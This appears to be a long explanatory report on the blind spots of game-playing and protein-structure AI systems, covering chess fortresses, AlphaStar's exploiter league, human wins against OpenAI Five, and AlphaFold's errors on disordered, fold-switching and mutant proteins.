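| Stockfish 8 | 32% |
| AlphaZero | 45% |
| Diverse team, one player's answer chosen by a rule | 50% |
| Diverse team, if any player was right | 55% |
| Stockfish 15 | 57% |
| Crystal, a version of Stockfish with code to detect fortresses | 58% |

The method in the fourth row can't be used in practice, because someone who already knows the answer has to choose the player. With a practical rule for choosing, the team solved only two or three more positions than AlphaZero, and the player that aimed only to win did just as well alone. Each AlphaZero program in the table also came from a single training run, so the evidence that diversity helps with fortresses is weak. The evidence is stronger for ordinary play, where the team scored 57% against AlphaZero from a set of unbalanced openings.

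Training on the puzzles had a much larger effect. Zahavy and colleagues used a smaller version of AlphaZero and started half of its self-play games from puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. It then solved 96% of the puzzles. Their figures for the same program before this training range from 4% to 41%, so the gain was between 55 and 92 percentage points.

The improvement did not extend far beyond the training positions. After training on a random 36 of the 53 positions, the program solved 15 of the other 17, but it solved only 2 of 17 when the researchers held back Penrose's best-known puzzle and all its variations. KataGo's training on hand-made positions had a similar limit.

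### Current engines, and whether a person can beat them

Stockfish can still misjudge a fortress during a real game. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela, using a transformer network, built one from a losing position. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still rated its advantage at 7 pawns. The game ended in a draw, although Stockfish's score had stayed above 3 for over 100 moves. A score above 3 normally means a better than 99% chance of winning.

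In another game against Stockfish, in April 2025, Leela gave up its queen to set up a fortress and drew after 132 moves. The Spectator Australia, which printed the game, notes that Stockfish won the match overall. Leela evaluates some fortresses better than Stockfish does, but that does not make it the stronger engine. A 2021 study that Zahavy and colleagues cite also found fortresses that Leela's best network failed to solve.

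Stockfish 19's developers trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions that they had rescored with a Leela network. Stockfish may therefore evaluate positions somewhat more as Leela does, but only a test on fortresses would show whether it does.

People sometimes miss fortresses too. In a 1970 game, Laszlo Hazai was losing and offered Arshak Petrosian his queen. Petrosian took it, and Hazai closed the position and drew.

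Beating an engine by exploiting a misjudgement is much harder than finding a position it misjudges. A fortress normally gives the weaker side only a draw, so a person wins only if the engine takes reckless risks to avoid the draw. This happened in 2008, when the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, by closing the position and offering sacrifices until Rybka overreached. Nakamura also had the more recent success that Zahavy and colleagues mention, a draw against a program called Mittens.

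Nobody appears to have beaten a current engine at full strength in this way. The player would have to survive long enough to reach a suitable position, and Stockfish's developers say version 18 is stronger than any human even on old hardware. For someone choosing a chess engine, fortresses are therefore mainly a reason to distrust its scores in blocked positions.

### AlphaStar's loss and the league of exploiters

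In StarCraft II, a war game, players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned first by imitating human games and then playing against other programs like itself. Its neural network produced each action directly, without searching ahead.

In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar won five games against each of two professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch. The conditions favoured AlphaStar. All the games used one map and one of StarCraft II's three factions, which was not the one TLO played professionally. AlphaStar was also not restricted to a limited camera view, and it could act more often than later versions.

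In an exhibition game the following month, MaNa beat a prototype of AlphaStar that had to move a camera around the map as people do. By most accounts, he kept flying a few units into AlphaStar's base (a "drop"). Each time, AlphaStar brought its main army home, which gave MaNa time to build a stronger army. The trick worked repeatedly in that game, so it probably exposed a real gap in AlphaStar's training, but one game is not enough to tell how reliably it would have won others.

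DeepMind's later version trained in a league designed to find such gaps. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain that ordinary self-play can go in circles. A program may learn to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat an older one. The league therefore kept frozen copies of past players, almost 900 by the end, and the main agents often trained against the ones that gave them most trouble. If an agent won a share w of its games against an opponent, it chose that opponent with a probability proportional to

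(1 − w)ᵏ

where k is a positive constant. With k = 2, an opponent that the agent beat half the time would come up 25 times as often as one it beat 90% of the time. An opponent that it always beat would never come up.

The league also contained exploiters, which were trained to find weaknesses rather than to play well in general. Three main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents. Once an exploiter was beating all of them in more than 70% of games, or had run out of time, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to its original state so it could look for a new weakness. Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could handle.

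AlphaStar's main agents learned, for example, to plug a gap in a defensive wall of buildings with a single unit. Vinyals attributed this habit especially to the exploiters, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*.

In a smaller experiment, adding the main exploiters raised the main agents' internal rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding the league exploiters raised it to 1,824. During the full training run, the main agents also improved against 17 test opponents they had not trained against, each built around a particular strategy. This is good evidence that the league made AlphaStar more robust, though the researchers chose the test strategies themselves.

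AlphaStar then played on the public ladder, the game's online ranking system. In October 2019, Google DeepMind (2019) announced that it had reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three factions and ranked above 99.8% of active players. The result was excellent but not clearly superhuman. The European server had about 90,000 ranked players, so roughly 180 would still have been above it. AlphaStar's ratings ranged from 5,835 to 6,275, depending on the faction, all below TLO's rating of about 6,336.

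AlphaStar's ladder games did not test whether people could learn to exploit it. It played under anonymous accounts, and the final evaluation included only 30 games per faction. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions do not directly measure how vulnerable it would be to an opponent who could play it repeatedly.

### OpenAI's Dota programs

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls one hero, and a team wins by destroying a particular building in the other team's base. Each team also has streams of weak computer-controlled fighters called creeps.

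In 2017, OpenAI's first Dota program beat a leading professional, Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, in a one-against-one version of the game. Other players soon found ways to beat it. By most accounts, the best-known trick was to get the program's creeps to chase the player's hero around the map, so that the player's own creeps could advance and destroy the program's tower. As with rings in Go, the program had probably gotten little practice against this in self-play. OpenAI later wrote that it had known the program would be exploitable "through clever strategies".

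Its successor, OpenAI Five, played the five-against-five game. In August 2018 it won a best-of-three match against a team that included four current or former professionals. It lost the third game after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it (OpenAI, 2018). Later that month it lost to professionals at The International, the annual world championship. OpenAI's *The International 2018* says that the program needed more training and bug fixes, and that some of its behaviour still came from hand-written scripts.

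On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none at a reduced version of Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the game used 17 of Dota's 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. Scripts decided which items the program bought and how it used its courier, a unit that delivers them.

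OpenAI then let the public play against it in the OpenAI Five Arena from April 18 to 21, to see whether people could find a reliable way to beat it. The program won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%) against 3,193 teams. That includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. The program won 99.0% of the other 4,117. The true win rate is probably between these two figures, since people mostly abandoned games they were losing.

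It took 459 games for a human team to beat OpenAI's Dota 2 program, according to Player.One. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. The players who beat the program were mostly very strong, and GamesBeat reports that 63% of them held Dota's highest rank.

One team beat the program ten times. At the program's overall loss rate, a team would need to play about 1,700 games to expect ten wins, so this was almost certainly not luck. The team may have found a repeatable weakness, or may have been much better than the others.

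Accounts of the other wins conflict. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three more teams won three games in a row each. Berner and colleagues count 29 winning teams, but if the remaining 25 had each won at least one game, humans would have won at least 44 games instead of 42. Player.One's count of 22 winning teams fits these figures better.

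OpenAI Five's training ended on April 22, 2019, the day after the Arena closed. The Arena results therefore cover only four days, which gave people little time to study the program and share what they learned. The results don't show how a program trained with current methods would perform.

### What it took to beat them

The number of games people needed to expose a weakness varied widely. MaNa won his sixth game against AlphaStar, although the version he beat was not the one that had won the first five. Dota players in the OpenAI Five Arena needed hundreds of games between them to get their first win. A chess composer doesn't need to play any, because anyone can set up a fortress on the board and check the engine's evaluation.

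The chess error is the easiest to reproduce but the hardest to use in a game, because a player cannot force the engine into a fortress. The cyclic attack in Go is more serious because a player who knows it can steer an ordinary game towards the losing position. In Dota, one team's ten wins are the closest the Arena results come to a repeatable exploit. MaNa's drops and the ladder games don't settle whether AlphaStar has one.

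More search reduces weaknesses in chess programs but does not eliminate them. Stockfish 15 solved 42% of the 53 test positions with two minutes per move and 57% with twenty. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five did not use search, so their developers had to remove weaknesses through training.

Training against more varied opponents seems to have helped AlphaStar most, probably because some of them were trained to find its weaknesses. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, with random changes to heroes and items, and a few teams still beat it. Further training still produced an adversary that beat the Go program KataGo after nine rounds of defence, which is a reason for caution about AlphaStar too. Vinyals and colleagues did not report a comparable attack on the finished AlphaStar, so their results show that the league of opponents reduced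 its weaknesses, but not how many remained.

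## AlphaFold on disordered and fold-switching proteins

Even without an adversary searching for its weaknesses, AlphaFold has trouble with some natural proteins. It predicts one structure for each protein, but many proteins don't have just one. Some contain disordered regions, which have no single stable structure, while fold-switching proteins have two different folded structures for the same sequence. Both are scarce among the solved structures AlphaFold was trained on, although disorder is very common in living cells.

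### From a sequence to a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues once linked. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind released in 2021, starts by searching databases for related proteins. It lines up their sequences in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), a table with one row per protein and one column per position in the chain.

The alignment contains indirect evidence about the protein's shape. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often favours a compensating mutation in the other, so their columns tend to change together. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) reports that about 98% of residue pairs linked in this way are close together in space.

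The Evoformer, one part of the network, reads the alignment and builds a pair representation, a table of numbers from which AlphaFold can estimate the distance between any two residues. The structure module then turns this table and the protein's sequence into three-dimensional coordinates. AlphaFold usually refines the result by feeding it back through the network several times, a process called recycling. On the first pass, the pair representation draws on the alignment but not on any structure AlphaFold has already predicted. AlphaFold also gives each residue a pLDDT score, an estimate from 0 to 100 of how accurately it has placed that residue. Users usually treat scores above 70 as confident.

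AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, replaces the structure module with a diffusion model. This model learns to remove random noise added to the atom positions in solved structures. To make a prediction, it starts from random positions and removes noise step by step. AlphaFold 3 can also model a protein together with DNA, RNA and small molecules.

AlphaFold's training data favour a single, ordered structure for each protein. Each example pairs a sequence with one solved structure. X-ray crystallography, which produced most of these structures, tends to capture a protein's most stable shape and cannot locate residues that move too much. Examples of proteins with two folds are also rare. The largest test of fold switching used 92 proteins, whereas OpenFold, an open reconstruction of AlphaFold 2, trained on more than 130,000 protein chains.

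### What AlphaFold draws where there is no structure

*The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* (2026) estimates that disordered regions make up 30–40% of the human proteome, the full set of human proteins. This is only a rough figure for the share of residues, because other papers give the same range for the share of proteins that are disordered.

AlphaFold 2 usually draws a disordered region as a loose strand stretching away from the folded parts, with low pLDDT. *Unlocking the secrets of SARS-CoV-2 nsp3* compares the strand's appearance to barbed wire. The strand is a useful sign that the region may be disordered, but not a prediction of its real shape.

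*Critical Assessment of Protein Intrinsic Disorder Round 3* (Mehdiabadi, Del Conte and colleagues, 2025) compared disorder-prediction programs on 319 proteins from DisProt, a database of experimentally confirmed disorder, using annotations that were not available when the programs were developed. Its main measure, AUC, is the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen disordered residue a higher disorder score than a randomly chosen ordered one. Scores based on how exposed each residue is in AlphaFold's structures reached an AUC of 0.950 for AlphaFold 2 and 0.947 for AlphaFold 3. The best specialised program reached 0.955.

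The test may overstate AlphaFold's performance, because the ordered residues in it came from solved structures, some of which AlphaFold could have trained on. On a second set of 204 proteins, where every residue without a disorder annotation counted as ordered, neither version ranked in the top ten. But that set counts correct predictions of disorder as errors if the disorder hasn't been annotated yet.

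### Invented order

AlphaFold 3's diffusion model can turn a disordered region into a compact structure that does not exist. The review *AlphaFold 3* explains that the model may treat real disorder as noise to remove. These false structures usually have pLDDT below 50, but they lack the loose, ribbon-like look that makes AlphaFold 2's uncertain regions easy to spot. To reduce the problem, the developers added predictions from a version of AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3's training data, so that it would learn to represent disordered regions as extended strands.

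Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, tested AlphaFold 3 on 72 mostly disordered proteins from DisProt. They counted a residue as ordered if its pLDDT was above 70 and disordered if it was below. AlphaFold 3's predictions differed from DisProt's annotations on 32% of residues. Gopalan and Narayanan classed 22% of all residues as hallucinations and another 10% as residues listed as disordered in DisProt that can become ordered under some conditions.

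The 22% figure includes residues that DisProt treats as ordered but AlphaFold 3 scored below 70, which are not cases of invented order. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* nevertheless cites it as the share of disordered residues for which AlphaFold 3 predicts an ordered structure. The figure may also include correct predictions of order that appears only in certain conditions, because 45 of the 72 proteins had no annotation of such changes. Two of the proteins with the most supposed hallucinations are building blocks of bacterial amyloid, a fibre in which they take an ordered shape. The study shows that AlphaFold 3 and DisProt often disagree on highly disordered proteins, but it does not give a reliable rate of invented structure.

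AlphaFold 2 also predicts ordered structure in disordered regions. Sarti and Cazals (2026), in *Fold or flop*, compared its predictions with DisProt annotations for 273 proteins that had no experimental structure. They grouped the predictions by how tightly the residues were packed. In some groups, AlphaFold 2 predicted helices or other regular structures, mostly long helices, for as much as 80% of the disordered residues.

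Sarti and Cazals then built a score for implausible structures and applied it to 23,393 predictions for human proteins. In 3,711 of these (15.8%), at least a tenth of the residues had a pLDDT of 70 or more but looked implausible by the new score. In 480 (2.1%), at least half did. These are not confirmed error rates, because the researchers trained the score partly on examples that their own rules had labelled implausible, and they say it still needs testing on newly solved structures.

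A predicted helix in a disordered region can also be partly right, because some disordered regions fold when they bind another molecule, and AlphaFold may predict the bound form. Gopalan and Narayanan tried to test this by adding known binding partners for 17 proteins. 89% of residues kept the same classification as ordered or disordered. This is consistent with AlphaFold 3 having already predicted the bound form, but it could also mean that AlphaFold 3 made little use of the partner.

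### Proteins with two folds

RfaH, a bacterial protein that helps control genes, is a well-studied fold switcher. One end of it is normally coiled into helices but refolds into a sheet of side-by-side strands when RfaH binds to a particular stretch of DNA and the enzyme copying that DNA. Lee and Porter estimate that perhaps 4–5% of proteins switch folds.

In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaFold on 92 fold-switching proteins. Both folds of every protein were in OpenFold's training set, so they were probably in AlphaFold 2's. For about 85% of the proteins, both folds were probably in AlphaFold 3's training set.

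The researchers compared predicted and experimental structures with the TM-score:

TM = (1/L) · Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²)

Here L is the number of residues, and dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and real positions of residue i when the two structures are aligned as closely as possible. The constant d₀ adjusts for the protein's length. A perfect match scores 1. The researchers scored only the part of each protein that switches. They counted a fold as predicted if at least one model scored above 0.6.

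Besides the standard programs, the researchers tested two methods that change the sequence alignment to encourage different predictions. SPEACH_AF masks some of the alignment's columns, and AF-cluster splits the alignment into groups of similar sequences and runs AlphaFold 2 on each group. Together, the programs and methods produced more than 280,000 predicted structures.

| Method | Proteins with both folds predicted |
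|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, standard version | 11 of 92 |
| AlphaFold 2, version for protein complexes | 12 of 92 |
| AlphaFold 3, with binding partners where possible | 7 of 92 |
| SPEACH_AF | 7 of 92 |
| AF-cluster | 18 of 92 |
| All methods combined | 32 of 92 (35%) |

Even the 35% success rate is generous, because one good model among thousands counted as a success. A biologist who did not already know the second fold would have to identify that model, and AlphaFold's confidence scores tended to be higher for the wrong ones.

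The sequence alignments often contained evidence that AlphaFold did not use. An earlier analysis had found signals for both folds in the alignments of 56 fold-switching proteins, but AlphaFold 2 missed one of the folds in 35 of them.

The researchers then made about 280,000 more models of seven proteins whose second folds were outside the training data. Five were distant relatives of RfaH. The other two were Sa1, an engineered protein that changes fold with temperature, and a human protein called BCCIPα. AlphaFold succeeded on one of the seven, the closest relative of the RfaH in its training data. AF-cluster produced helical forms of four of the RfaH relatives, but with low confidence, and it also produced them for two relatives that do not switch folds.

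The difference between 35% and one in seven is only weak evidence that AlphaFold does worse on unseen proteins. If its true success rate on them were also 35%, it would still get one or none of seven right about 24% of the time. Most of the seven are also related to each other, so they provide less evidence than seven independent proteins would.

*AlphaFold2 has more to learn about protein energy landscapes* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported 23 successes among 93 proteins. The published version dropped one protein and added AlphaFold 3, which succeeded on only two proteins that AlphaFold 2 had missed, so most of the increase from 23 to 32 successes came from the AlphaFold 2 methods. Both versions report one success in seven for proteins outside the training data.

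### Evidence of memorization

Experiments on the source of AlphaFold 2's predictions provide stronger evidence. Given the full RfaH alignment, it predicted the sheet form without recycling, but the same end of the protein became increasingly helical with recycling. Because the program samples the alignment afresh in each recycling round, the researchers also ran each sample separately without recycling, and every one gave the sheet form. The helical form therefore seems to come from what the network learned in training, not from the alignment.

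In another test, the researchers gave AlphaFold 2 only the sequence of the switching end, with no related proteins. All 25 models were helical, but in the laboratory that piece forms a sheet when it is on its own. So AlphaFold 2 had reproduced a structure from its probable training data in a setting where that structure was wrong.

XCL1, a human immune protein, has one fold as a single molecule and another when two copies pair up. AlphaFold 2 predicted the paired form correctly from the sequence alone, but none of the alignment-based methods could. AlphaFold 3 was given an alignment and the number of copies, but its predicted pair does not match experiment. It seems to have treated contacts within one molecule as contacts between the two.

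Results like these could still reflect general rules about which sequences form helices. Removing the second folds from the training data is a more direct test. Bryant and Noé had already built a suitable network, CFold, which has the same design as AlphaFold 2 but was trained on a smaller set of more than 50,000 structures, with alternative conformations left out. According to Lee and Porter, CFold predicted 57% of the alternative conformations in its original test, mostly small or moderate changes of shape.

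Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, tested CFold on eight fold-switching proteins, generating 1,300 to 4,300 models of each. From full sequence alignments, CFold predicted every fold it had trained on, including both folds of one protein, but none of the seven second folds it had not seen. Alignments limited to branches of each protein's family tree let it predict one of the seven, a form of the bacterial clock protein KaiB. That prediction failed under a stricter TM-score threshold of 0.8.

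This is good evidence that AlphaFold 2 relied on structures in its training data, since it had correctly predicted the second folds of most of these proteins. AlphaFold 2 might also have learned more general rules from its larger training set. Schafer and Porter consider this less likely because the AlphaFold 2 design performs nearly as well overall with 10,000 training structures as with more than 100,000. But good overall accuracy does not show that 50,000 structures are enough to learn something as rare as fold switching. CFold's training data also contained almost no examples of one sequence with two shapes. Retraining AlphaFold 2 with only the tested second folds removed would settle the question, but it would take a great deal of computing.

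Lee and Porter report that CFold also predicts a bundle of helices from the sequence of RfaH's switching end alone. CFold's training data did not include RfaH's helical form, so AlphaFold 2 may not have needed to memorize that form to make the same prediction in the single-sequence test. CFold's failure to produce the helical form from the full alignment is better evidence for memorization.

### BCCIPα and other misleading relatives

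BCCIPα and BCCIPβ are two versions of a human protein involved in DNA repair. About 80% of their sequences match, but their structures are completely different. BCCIPβ is widespread among animals, plants and fungi, whereas BCCIPα occurs only in primates and a few other species. AlphaFold 2 and 3 predict BCCIPβ well but give BCCIPα the same fold. In the test of seven unseen proteins, 54% of the BCCIPα models had BCCIPβ's fold, and none had the structure found by experiment.

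Memorization may not be the only cause. Most of BCCIPα's relatives in the databases probably fold like BCCIPβ, so its alignment also points towards the wrong structure. AlphaFold's prediction may also be correct for BCCIPα on its own. The experimental structure shows it attached to another protein, and nobody has determined its structure alone. However, adding the partner to the input did not change the prediction, so AlphaFold is wrong about the pair.

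*Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (Chakravarty, Lee and Porter, 2024) describes a clearer case. Human pro-interleukin-18 is an immune protein that becomes active after losing its first 36 residues, and its structure before this loss differs from the active form's. Both versions of AlphaFold confidently predict the active form's structure for pro-interleukin-18, so their confidence scores don't reveal the error.

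### Recovering the second fold

Changing the alignment helps in some cases. SPEACH_AF produced alternative shapes for almost all of the 16 proteins tested, none of which were fold switchers. AF-cluster recovered both folds in three of six fold-switching families. Wayment-Steele and colleagues, who developed AF-cluster, argue that evolution leaves different signals in different groups of related sequences, and that clustering separates those signals.

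The main critics of this explanation are Lauren Porter and her colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health, who also ran most of the fold-switching tests described above. Their paper *Sequence clustering confounds AlphaFold2* (Schafer, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2024) reports that random samples of the alignment worked better than clusters, and that AF-cluster mistook some single-fold KaiB proteins for fold switchers.

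Wayment-Steele and colleagues responded by shuffling the columns of 12 clusters, which should destroy the links between positions. AlphaFold 2 then found the right folds less often, which suggests those links had helped. Lee and Porter ran the original 12 clusters through CFold, and none of its 1,200 models matched the experimental structures.

Both results can be correct. Links between positions may help AlphaFold 2 reach a fold from its training data without being enough to predict a new one. The CFold result matters more to a user who wants to discover new fold switchers, because the second folds of those proteins would not be in the training data.

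Porter's group has since used AlphaFold's reliance on familiar structures. *Large-scale predictions of alternative protein conformations by AlphaFold2-based sequence association* (Lee, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) introduced CF-random, which gives AlphaFold 2 very small random samples of the alignment and found more second folds than earlier methods. In a related approach, AlphaFold 2 predicts the missing fold of Sa1, the engineered protein that AlphaFold had failed on, when it receives only Sa1 and one relative with that fold. The relative's structure was probably in the training data, so AlphaFold 2 can transfer a known fold to a new sequence.

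### Models trained to produce many structures

Other developers train models to output an ensemble, a set of structures that ideally appear in the same proportions as in nature. Microsoft researchers published one such model, BioEmu, in 2025. They trained it on static structures, more than 200 milliseconds of simulated protein motion and measurements of protein stability. They report that it captures large movements between parts of a protein, partial unfolding and the opening of hidden pockets, including in proteins left out of training. They also report errors of about 1 kilocalorie per mole in the energy differences between states, which at room temperature is enough to change the predicted ratio between two states by a factor of about five.

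These results are promising, but most of the movements leave much of the protein's structure intact. Fold switching usually takes seconds or longer, so simulations lasting milliseconds or less are unlikely to include many examples. Lee and Porter report that EigenFold, an earlier ensemble model, handled local changes well but did poorly on fold switchers. SimpleFold, a newer model from Apple, missed the second folds of KaiB and another protein, Mad2, though AlphaFold-based methods can predict them.

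### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

AlphaFold's prediction for pro-interleukin-18 is an error by any standard, because the user asked for the structure of one protein and got the structure of another. AlphaFold 3's prediction for a pair of XCL1 molecules is too, because the program accepts two copies as input and is meant to predict how they fit together. A confidently predicted helix in a disordered region is also an error, unless the region forms that helix when it binds something.

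When AlphaFold predicts only one of a protein's two folds, its answer can be correct but incomplete. It was built to predict a likely structure, not every structure a protein can take or how common each one is. It also has no input for temperature, so it cannot predict which fold the protein Sa1 will take at a given temperature. The low-confidence strands it produces in disordered regions are not errors either, as long as users don't treat them as real shapes.

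When a method generates many models to search for a second fold, its false leads count against it. For the fold-switching proteins that Chakravarty and colleagues tested, an average of 43% of confident models resembled neither known fold, with rates ranging from below 3% for some proteins to above 50% for others. A laboratory that followed up such predictions could spend months looking for a structure that does not exist.

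## Structure predictors on point mutations and unfamiliar binding partners

Fold-switching proteins are uncommon, but almost every protein has mutant forms, and most drugs work by binding to a protein. Structure predictors have trouble with both mutations and binding because a small change to a protein or its binding partner can have a large physical effect while leaving most of the predictor's evidence unchanged.

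### One residue among thousands

A point mutation replaces a single residue in a protein. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern, 2026) cites estimates that 50–80% of possible mutations leave a protein's folded structure largely intact. Others can destroy it, because the folded form of most proteins is only slightly more stable than the unfolded one. A bulky or charged residue in a tightly packed spot can be enough to make the protein unfold.

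A point mutation barely changes the multiple sequence alignment. In an alignment of 1,000 related proteins, each 200 residues long, it alters one of 200,000 entries. A database search with the mutant sequence finds nearly the same relatives, and the alignment's columns still indicate the same contacts.

AlphaFold's training data contained almost no examples of mutations that stop a protein from folding, because a protein that fails to fold rarely yields a structure to archive. Buel and Walters (2022), in *Can AlphaFold2 predict the impact of missense mutations on structure?*, point out that there is no database of mutations that disrupt structure. In a statement quoted by Pak, Markhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Using AlphaFold to predict the impact of single mutations on protein stability*, AlphaFold's developers say they do not expect it to produce an unfolded structure for a protein with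 a destabilizing mutation.

### Three proteins that should have unfolded

Buel and Walters tested AlphaFold 2 on parts of three human proteins, each with a mutation known to disrupt its structure. The proteins were Rad23, the motor protein myosin VI, and BRCA1, where the mutation is associated with breast cancer. AlphaFold 2 predicted a folded structure close to the normal one each time.

In *Rosetta Energy Analysis of AlphaFold2 models*, Stein and Mchaourab (2024) repeated the test with 50 models per protein. They entered each mutation in the input sequence alone or in every row of the alignment. The table gives the average TM-score between these models and AlphaFold's structure for the normal full-length protein.

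| Protein | No mutation | Mutation in input only | Mutation in every row |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRCA1 | 0.986 | 0.976 | 0.974 |
| Rad23 | 0.941 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Myosin VI | 0.831 | 0.842 | 0.851 |

Stein and Mchaourab conclude that AlphaFold 2 does respond to point mutations. Several of the resulting differences in its predictions are statistically significant, but they are tiny, and the myosin models moved slightly closer to the normal structure. A biologist could not tell from these changes that the protein loses its structure.

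AlphaFold 2 did better when a mutation turned one folded structure into another. For a mutant of the enzyme isocyanide hydratase, one of AlphaFold's five networks predicted the full change of shape, but which one depended on how the researchers entered the mutation. For XylE, a transport protein, the predicted shape changed only when the mutation was in every row of the input sequence alignment. A user who didn't already know the mutant's structure would have had little reason to pick the correct prediction.

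### Confidence and strain

Pak and colleagues tested whether AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, falls when a mutation makes a protein's fold less stable. They used 1,154 mutations in 73 proteins for which laboratories had measured ΔΔG, the change in the fold's stability. The correlation between ΔΔG and the change in pLDDT was −0.17 at the mutated residue, which accounts for about 3% of the variation, and 0.02 when pLDDT was averaged over the whole protein. Across 796 mutants of green fluorescent protein, the scores' correlation with brightness was also weak, at about 0.17.

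McBride, Polev and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaFold2 can predict single-mutation effects*, measured the predicted structures themselves and got a more favourable result. Their measure, effective strain, is the average relative change in the distances between a residue and its neighbours within 13 ångströms (Å; 1 Å is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). They compared pairs of proteins that differed by one to three mutations and found that strain in the predicted structures correlated with strain in the experimental ones, most strongly at the mutated site.

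Predicted strain also tracked some effects on function. Its correlation with brightness was −0.93 for blue fluorescence, −0.76 for red and −0.67 for green. The green result came from the same dataset that Pak and colleagues had used, so much of the disagreement is about what to measure. But McBride and colleagues measured strain at a different residue for each colour, and someone studying a new protein without brightness data might not know which residue to choose. Many of the blue and red variants also had several mutations, and the strong correlations held only within eight mutations of the natural protein.

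The two sets of findings are compatible. AlphaFold 2 can often identify which mutations disturb a structure more than others, but it sometimes underestimates the disturbance. In one bacterial protein, the experimental structures of the normal and mutant forms differed by 1.6 Å, while the predicted structures differed by 0.3 Å. McBride and colleagues also do not claim that a protein will fold into the structure AlphaFold predicts. They tested average pLDDT on 147 related sequences, 40 of which fold in the laboratory, and it did not distinguish those 40 from the rest.

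AlphaFold 2 can fail to predict the effect of a mutation that unfolds a protein, but it can also overreact to other sequence changes. *AF2-Mutation* (2023) describes a search for changes that move its prediction as far as possible. For one protein, three rounds of search lowered an accuracy score from 91 to 72 out of 100, and a fourth lowered it much further.

### AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 on 6,967 mutants

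Liu and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on newer models. They collected 6,967 pairs of normal and mutant proteins with experimental structures, and required at least five separate structures of each normal protein. Repeat structures of the same protein always differ a little, so these gave a baseline. For residue i, the difference between structures p and q is

D = √[(1/N) · Σ (rᵢⱼ(p) − rᵢⱼ(q))²]

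where rᵢⱼ is the distance from residue i to neighbour j, and N is the number of neighbours. Liu and colleagues averaged D over normal–mutant pairs and divided it by the average over pairs of normal structures. A ratio of 1 means that the mutation changed no more than repeating the experiment would.

Across all mutations, the correlation on a logarithmic scale between AlphaFold 3's predicted ratio and the real one was about 0.55 at the mutated site. For mutations whose effect was more than five standard deviations above the baseline, it fell to about 0.2. Keeping only predictions with pLDDT of at least 90 did not help. Boltz-2, an open model released in 2025, gave similar results.

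Some of that fall could be statistical, since correlations tend to shrink when a test keeps only part of the range, but this probably isn't the whole explanation. The change in the residues' exposure to water, calculated from the real mutant structures, correlated with the ratio at about 0.6 however large the mutation's effect was. AlphaFold 3's average error also grew with the size of the effect.

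Most of the mutants were probably in AlphaFold 3's training data. For 181 that were not, the correlation was lower throughout and became negative for the largest effects, although the estimate is imprecise with so few cases. This test still omits the worst mutations, because only mutants that fold well enough to crystallize can be included.

McBride and colleagues found earlier that AlphaFold 2's predictions agreed better with experiments when a mutation had a large effect, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' results. The two studies used different models and defined a large effect differently, so it is unclear which pattern is more general.

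A simpler way for users to study mutations is to give AlphaFold's structure of the normal protein to a separate program designed to estimate their effects. Akdel, Pires and colleagues (2022), in *A structural biology community assessment of AlphaFold2 applications*, tried this with three such programs and 117,135 mutations, and found that AlphaFold's structures worked at least as well as experimental ones. Stein and Mchaourab ranked mutants of one viral enzyme fairly well (an absolute correlation of 0.73) by scoring AlphaFold's models with Rosetta, a program that estimates a structure's energy. Differences in the models' shapes were almost useless for ranking the mutants. Neither approach makes AlphaFold itself sensitive to mutations, and Pak and colleagues note that programs of this kind reach a correlation with ΔΔG of only 0.59 or less in independent tests.

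### Spoiling the binding site

A co-folding model predicts a protein's structure together with the molecules bound to it. A small bound molecule is called a ligand, and its position and orientation are its pose. Researchers usually count a pose as correct if its atoms are within 2 Å (root mean square) of their experimental positions. AlphaFold 3 achieved this for about 81% of complexes on a standard test, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. Given the binding site's location, it reached 93%, while AutoDock Vina, an older physics-based program, reached about 60%.

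Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether co-folding models change their predictions when mutations should make binding impossible. Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that holds the energy-carrying molecule ATP in a pocket, where several positively charged residues anchor the negatively charged ATP. The researchers used three sets of mutations, each replacing all 11 residues that touch ATP. The first used glycine, which has almost no side chain, to remove most of the contacts. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily, to fill the pocket. The third replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity.

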